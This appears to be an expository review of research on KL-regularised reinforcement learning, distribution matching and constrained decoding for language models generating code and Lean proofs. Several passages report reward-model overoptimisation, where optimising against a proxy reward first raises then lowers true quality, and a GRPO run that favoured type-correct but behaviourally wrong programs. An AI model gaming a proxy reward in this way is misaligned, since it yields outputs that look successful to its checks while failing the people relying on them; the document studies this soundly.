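KL-regularised reinforcement learning met the requirements far more often, but in three of the four rows it ended further from the target than the original model was. The direction of the divergence may partly explain this. The settings probably contributed too, because the authors let this method move about 6 nats from the original model. The target for science words is only 2.8 nats away, so the generator could drift twice as far as necessary. For "amazing", where the target is 6 nats away, the method did move closer to it.

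### The thesis

Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), has a declaration dated September 2023 and appeared online the following year. In the acknowledgements, Korbak calls the internship at Naver "a pivotal moment" and says half the material came from it. The thesis consists of four papers: the Bayesian paper, the paper with the theorem and the baseline, the follow-up on models that take prompts, and a 2023 paper on pretraining. It does not include the code paper, but Korbak cites that paper as an example of collapse and as the closest precursor of the follow-up's code experiments.

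In the pretraining chapter, Korbak and his co-authors moved the conditioning to an earlier stage. They trained networks of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, each with one of three preferences: no toxic language, no personal information, or Python that follows the PEP8 style guide. They used automatic scorers instead of human judges. For Python, the tool pycodestyle counted style violations in 1.5 million files, and each line received its own score.

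Conditional training, the most successful method overall, puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line and later generates text after the "good" marker. This lets the model learn from bad text without imitating it. Its target is again a product a(x)b(x), where a(x) is now the probability of a text in the training data instead of under the original model, and b(x) is the probability that the text is marked good. The average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining.

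Training was less clearly successful for Python style. Leaving out badly scored files reduced violations more than conditional training did. On HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, models trained for style solved a smaller share than the ordinarily pretrained model, and only the filtered model caught up with it when each had 100 attempts per problem.

Feedback throughout pretraining also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning with feedback. The authors left KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the method the thesis analyses most closely, out of the comparison because their attempts with it were not competitive.

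In his conclusion, Korbak writes that these methods are "far from being satisfactory solutions to the alignment problem, even for current LMs". He names four gaps: researchers know little about how different ways of approximating a target behave; a single reward cannot represent people who disagree; human judges will struggle to assess models more capable than themselves; and the usual objective does not make a model report its uncertainty reliably.

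### Objections to the Bayesian view

A generator can match its target closely and still produce the wrong output if the reward is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a large reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of texts, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the score the large model gave the language model's output first rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the small models learned almost nothing.

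In Bayesian terms, the target itself is wrong, so approximating it more closely can make the result worse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that a reward model is always a proxy. Korbak partly answers this problem in the thesis, arguing that because nobody can be certain of having the right reward, it is safer to stay near a model of human text, which carries information about human preferences that the reward does not capture. How much protection this gives depends on β and the quality of the original model.

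Another objection is that the penalty may be unnecessary. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the large model's score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Their runs without an explicit penalty also improved before they deteriorated, which weakens the claim that reinforcement learning fails without a target distribution, although the algorithm they used does limit how far the model moves in each step.

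Hubinger and colleagues conclude that explicit penalties often add little beyond early stopping, and they doubt that the equivalence proof covers early stopping. They also point out that in Gao's experiment the penalised models got more reward from the small reward model than unpenalised models at the same distance from the original model, so the penalised models had learned something different. The theorem predicts this extra reward. No distribution equally far from the original model can have a higher average reward than p_β, because it would then score higher than p_β on the objective. The extra reward was worthless in that experiment because the small reward model was an imperfect measure of quality.

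The theorem also doesn't establish what kind of system training produces. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether a model after RLHF still predicts text under some condition or has become an agent that pursues reward. They consider it plausible but uncertain that the model is still a predictor. Korbak claims only that the optimum of the objective is a conditioned distribution, and distinguishes this from the stronger claim that trained models are such predictors.

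Korbak, Perez and Buckley admit that their view offers "limited guidance for design choices", such as how to set β. It also doesn't explain why, in RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues, average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Based on this view, Hubinger and colleagues recommend using the logarithm of an estimated probability as the reward, or at least capping the reward, so that the size of the update stays bounded.

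For compilability, the theory gives the β needed to reach a target share of compilable code. The optimum multiplies the odds of compiling by exp(1/β), so raising the share from 56% to 99% takes a β of about 0.23. A reward model's score does not translate into a share of acceptable texts in this way, so developers have to find β by trial and error.

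## Later experiments with automatic checks

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues extended the 2021 method to text generated from a prompt, in a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Each prompt c has its own target distribution and its own normalising constant Z(c), the share of the original model's completions of c that pass the check.

### A constant for each prompt

The extended algorithm, conditional KL-DPG, estimates Z(c) as it trains. For code, the prompts were function signatures (a function's name and arguments). In each round the algorithm picks 32 signatures, and the generator writes 64 function bodies for each. Every body x gets the weight P(x)/π(x | c), where P(x) is now a(x | c) multiplied by the check. The average of a signature's 64 weights estimates its Z(c), and the algorithm divides each weight by that estimate before updating the network.

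The division keeps easy signatures from dominating the training. If 58 of the 64 bodies compile for an easy signature in the first round and 6 of 64 for a hard one, each compiling body counts as 64/58 (about 1.1) for the easy signature and 64/6 (about 10.7) for the hard one. Each signature then contributes a total of 64.

The estimate is poor when successes are very rare. If only 1% of a signature's completions compile, all 64 fail in about half of the rounds, and the signature contributes nothing in those rounds.

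### Python functions with a given signature

For the code experiment, Korbak and colleagues used the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, a freely available language model whose training data included 85 GiB of source code from GitHub. They took 5,000 signatures from Python150 for training and 5,000 for testing, and never showed the model the original function bodies. They cut off any text beyond the end of the function, then applied the same check as in 2021 to the signature and generated body together.

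Compilability rose from about 40% to about 65%, while the length of the functions and the size of their syntax trees stayed close to the original model's. Another run checked functions against Python's style guide, and a function passed only if the tool pycodestyle found no violations. This was a strict test, since the original model's functions averaged four violations each. Violations fell, and compilability rose too, because many style violations are also compilation errors.

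The comparison now included KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which the 2021 experiment had not tested. Reinforce again produced shorter functions. The KL-regularised method produced simple code with severe repetition, such as variable names that repeat `_items` until the text ends, or the line `self.kwargs = kwargs` over and over. Its functions became longer, but their syntax trees became smaller.

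The penalty for diverging from the original model probably allows such output because a small language model that has just repeated a phrase several times gives a high probability to repeating it again. Further repetition therefore adds little to the penalty, and it carries little risk of a syntax error. The penalty was also loose, since Korbak and colleagues adjusted it to aim for a divergence of 6 nats from the original model, whereas a target with Z(c) = 0.4 is only 0.92 nats away.

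To test how much the separate constants mattered, they also ran a version that used one running average for all prompts. It did nearly as well on code but clearly worse on news summaries, where it began to move away from the target again after about 500 of the 1,000 rounds. The check for summaries required at least four named people, places or organisations, all of which had to appear in the article, and the chance of passing varied greatly between articles. The chance of compiling varied much less between signatures. When Z(c) is almost constant, one learning rate can absorb it, as in the unprompted case.

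### A proof checker in place of the compiler

About a third of the functions from a generator trained this way still failed to compile. Most later work with automatic checkers made a different compromise by using the checker's result as a reward. Early examples include CompCoder (2022) and PPOCoder (2023), which fine-tuned code models with compiler feedback in the reward. PPOCoder also rewarded similarity to a reference program and included a KL penalty, which reduces the incentive to generate trivial programs.

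Germán Kruszewski and Marc Dymetman, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, returned to the question with two colleagues in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025). They replaced the compiler with Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. The prompt is a theorem, and the target is the original model's distribution over proofs with the incorrect ones removed. Lean is a much better check for proofs than a compiler is for code, because a proof that Lean accepts does prove the theorem, whereas a function can compile and still be pointless.

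The experiments started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters, and used 10,000 solvable problems, with 200 held out for testing. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 attempted proofs. In most runs, these were four attempts at each of 128 problems. Four attempts give only a rough estimate of a theorem's normalising constant, but estimating it in advance from 128 attempts brought no clear benefit.

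#### Between forward and reverse KL

Instead of choosing between forward and reverse KL, Kruszewski and colleagues used a family of measures with a setting α between 0 and 1:

D_α(π, p) = ( 1 − Σ π(x)^α · p(x)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) ).

As α approaches 0, this becomes the forward divergence, and as α approaches 1, it becomes the reverse divergence. In training, a correct proof gets the weight (p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) and an incorrect one gets 0. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline from both weights.

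If the generator produces one correct proof a quarter as often as it should and another four times as often as it should, their weights at α = 0 are 4 and 0.25, as in KL-DPG, so the rare proof counts sixteen times as much. At α = 0.5 the weights are 2 and 0.5. At α = 0.999 they are almost equal, and the method behaves like Reinforce.

Kruszewski and colleagues also prove a formula that shows what each setting rewards. Let s be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct, and π′ its output with the incorrect ones removed. Then

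D_α(π, p) = (1 − s^α) / ( α(1 − α) ) + s^α · D_α(π′, p).

The left-hand term penalizes failures, and the right-hand term penalizes the wrong mixture of successes. When 56% of outputs are correct, the penalty for failures is 0.58 when α is close to 0, 1.01 at α = 0.5 and about 440 at α = 0.999. Near α = 1, this penalty outweighs nearly everything else, so training mostly improves the success rate and does little for variety.

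#### Results

The main comparison was with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO generates several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct proof among 256 attempts.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
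| None (original model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

The model trained with GRPO and no penalty solved far more problems than the original model on the first attempt, but the original model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. With 256 attempts, the GRPO model solved 162 of the 200 problems (81.0%) and the original model solved 173 (86.5%). Training had made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but had made some hard ones unsolvable within the same number of attempts. For one theorem, the GRPO model produced the same proof 16 times. Three other reward-maximising algorithms without a penalty also did worse than the original model with 256 attempts, solving between 81.0% and 84.5% of the problems.

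The advantage of α = 0.25 over the original model is less certain, because it amounts to four problems. Neighbouring settings sometimes differed by more. For example, pass@256 was 86.0% at α = 0.96 and 81.5% at α = 0.97, a gap of nine problems.

The strongly penalised version of GRPO also came within three problems of the best result. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, but this version kept its variety while also minimising a reverse KL divergence. The version that lost variety had no penalty and therefore no target distribution. The results support having a target more clearly than they support a particular direction of divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the choice of divergence matters because it changes the best reachable model or because it changes the course of training.

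All the methods started from the same model, so the scores compare training objectives and don't show how well the strongest current systems prove theorems. Kruszewski and colleagues name two limitations. The first is that training is unstable for α of about 0.5 or less unless they cap the weights. With their cap, at α = 0, a correct proof's weight stops growing once the generator produces it less than one-eleventh as often as it should. The "α = 0" row is therefore KL-DPG with less protection for the rarest proofs. The second limitation is that they tested only theorem proving with one model, and they leave code generation to future work. Neither their experiment nor the 2021 one includes the simpler baseline of training on a fixed set of filtered samples.

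### Variety against first attempts

Maximising the reward alone narrowed what the models produced, with both checkers and at sizes from about 120 million to 7 billion parameters. The models wrote one-line functions in Python and could no longer prove some theorems in Lean.

The experiments also show the same drawback of matching the target. The exact target contains no failures, but generators trained to match it failed more often than generators trained for reward. The α = 0 model failed 38% of the time on a single attempt at a Lean theorem, compared with 30% for unpenalised GRPO. Korbak and colleagues print nine completions per method from the compilability experiment. All nine from KL-regularised reinforcement learning compile, compared with four from conditional KL-DPG. The difference arises because matching minimises forward KL. Raising the success rate from 62% to 70% lowers this divergence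 by only 0.12 nats, whereas dropping a group of valid outputs altogether makes it infinite.

Which fault matters more depends on how people use the model. A programmer who sees one suggestion benefits from a higher success rate, provided the suggestion is not trivial. A prover that can make hundreds of attempts and check them all benefits more from variety, because one success is enough and the checker removes the failures.

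### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding avoids failures without training when a checker can test the required property on unfinished text. The checker rejects any token that would leave no way to complete a valid program, and the sampler then draws another.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built such a checker for a large part of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler also checks types. The compiler reports an error if, for example, a function that expects text receives a number. Type errors made up 94% of the compilation errors in code from six open models, and syntax errors made up the other 6%.

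The checker has to search ahead. After `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` takes text, it looks for operations that turn a number into text. It finds `.toString()` and allows that continuation, but it rejects a comma, which would leave a number as the argument. With the smallest model, the checker accepted the first token the model drew 99.4% of the time.

Compilation errors fell by about three quarters on HumanEval and by more than half on MBPP, another set of small programming problems. When the models wrote programs from a description, the share that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5%. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP. However, Mündler and colleagues used the constrained output only when the ordinary output had failed to compile, because their checker did not cover all of TypeScript and they wanted to imitate one that did.

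#### Valid programs in the wrong proportions

Even a perfect checker changes the relative probabilities of valid programs, as in the four-program example. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this for grammars in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the distortion with 17 valid strings that are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17. One such set consists of 00000 and the sixteen five-digit binary strings that begin with 1. If the model picks every digit at random, half of its strings begin with 0, and the checker forces all of these to become 00000. That string ends up with a probability of 1/2, and each of the others has 1/32.

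An incomplete checker does more damage, because it also rejects valid programs. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the TypeScript checker again on the same six models, this time using its output in every case. Generation without the checker passed more tests in nearly every comparison. For Qwen2.5-32B on HumanEval, at the lowest randomness setting, the pass rate was 82.3% without the checker and 72.3% with it.

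The checker does not support calls to functions that the program defines further down. In one example, the model began to call `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined a few lines later. The checker stopped it after `is`, and the model completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model got stuck in a loop until it ran out of time, so the guarantee of validity holds only for programs the model finishes. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs that the smallest model wrote and the real compiler accepted.

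The two results are consistent because Mündler and colleagues used the checker on programs that had already failed, where it could do little harm. Biagiola and colleagues also tested a complete checker for TOML, a simple configuration file format. With it, constrained generation outperformed ordinary generation by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one.

They then tried to fit the model to the incomplete checker, using GRPO with a reward of 1 for passing it and a small KL penalty. The share of ordinary HumanEval output that passed the checker rose from 72% to 92%, but the test pass rate of the smallest model's ordinary programs fell by 3.7 percentage points. Biagiola and colleagues suggest that the reward favoured programs with correct types but wrong behaviour. They took the training problems from the benchmarks they used to measure the result, so the checker pass rate may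 improve less on new problems.

*GrammarRL* (2026) combines the two techniques differently. It also blocks invalid tokens during training, and it rewards finished outputs while penalizing KL divergence from the original model. The generator can then learn to avoid openings that are valid but lead to poor results.

### Exact samples without training

As models have improved, discarding programs that don't compile has come to require fewer attempts. In the experiments of Biagiola and colleagues, 98% of Qwen2.5-32B's ordinary HumanEval programs compiled, as did 92% of those by a model with 2 billion parameters. These are open models from 2024, and the TypeScript compiler is stricter than the Python syntax check of 2021. At 98%, discarding takes an average of 1.02 attempts per success, and the target distribution is 0.02 nats from the original model. Training on compilability can therefore improve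 little on short, self-contained functions.

Discarding invalid outputs still takes many attempts when the format is unusual or the rules are tight. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of attempts in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*. Their algorithm, CARS, records dead ends, which are openings that cannot lead to a valid output. For each partial text s, it tracks the probability of avoiding all the dead ends found so far. That probability is an upper limit on C(s), the chance of ending with a valid output, which *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls "expected future grammaticality". CARS reweights the next tokens with this limit in place of C(s) and discards any output that still fails. The remaining outputs follow the target distribution exactly, and every attempt can add dead ends to the record, so later attempts fail less often.

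Parys and colleagues tested CARS by having a model with 8 billion parameters translate 1,034 questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. With CARS, 57.8% of the queries returned the right result, compared with 52.5% when the sampler only blocked invalid tokens. Plain discarding samples the same distribution as CARS and, as expected, had a similar success rate of 57.6%, but it needed 2.06 attempts per query, compared with 1.11 for CARS. The approximate samplers from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* and *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) reached about 57% with ten attempts. In this test, keeping the model's own proportions among valid programs also produced correct programs more often.

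CARS depends on finding errors early. If an output can go wrong only at its twentieth token, each failure rules out just one long opening, which has very little probability. In one test, which required SQL test files of a prescribed form, no exact method produced 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts. Unit tests are even harder for this approach because they check only finished programs, so there are no early errors to record.
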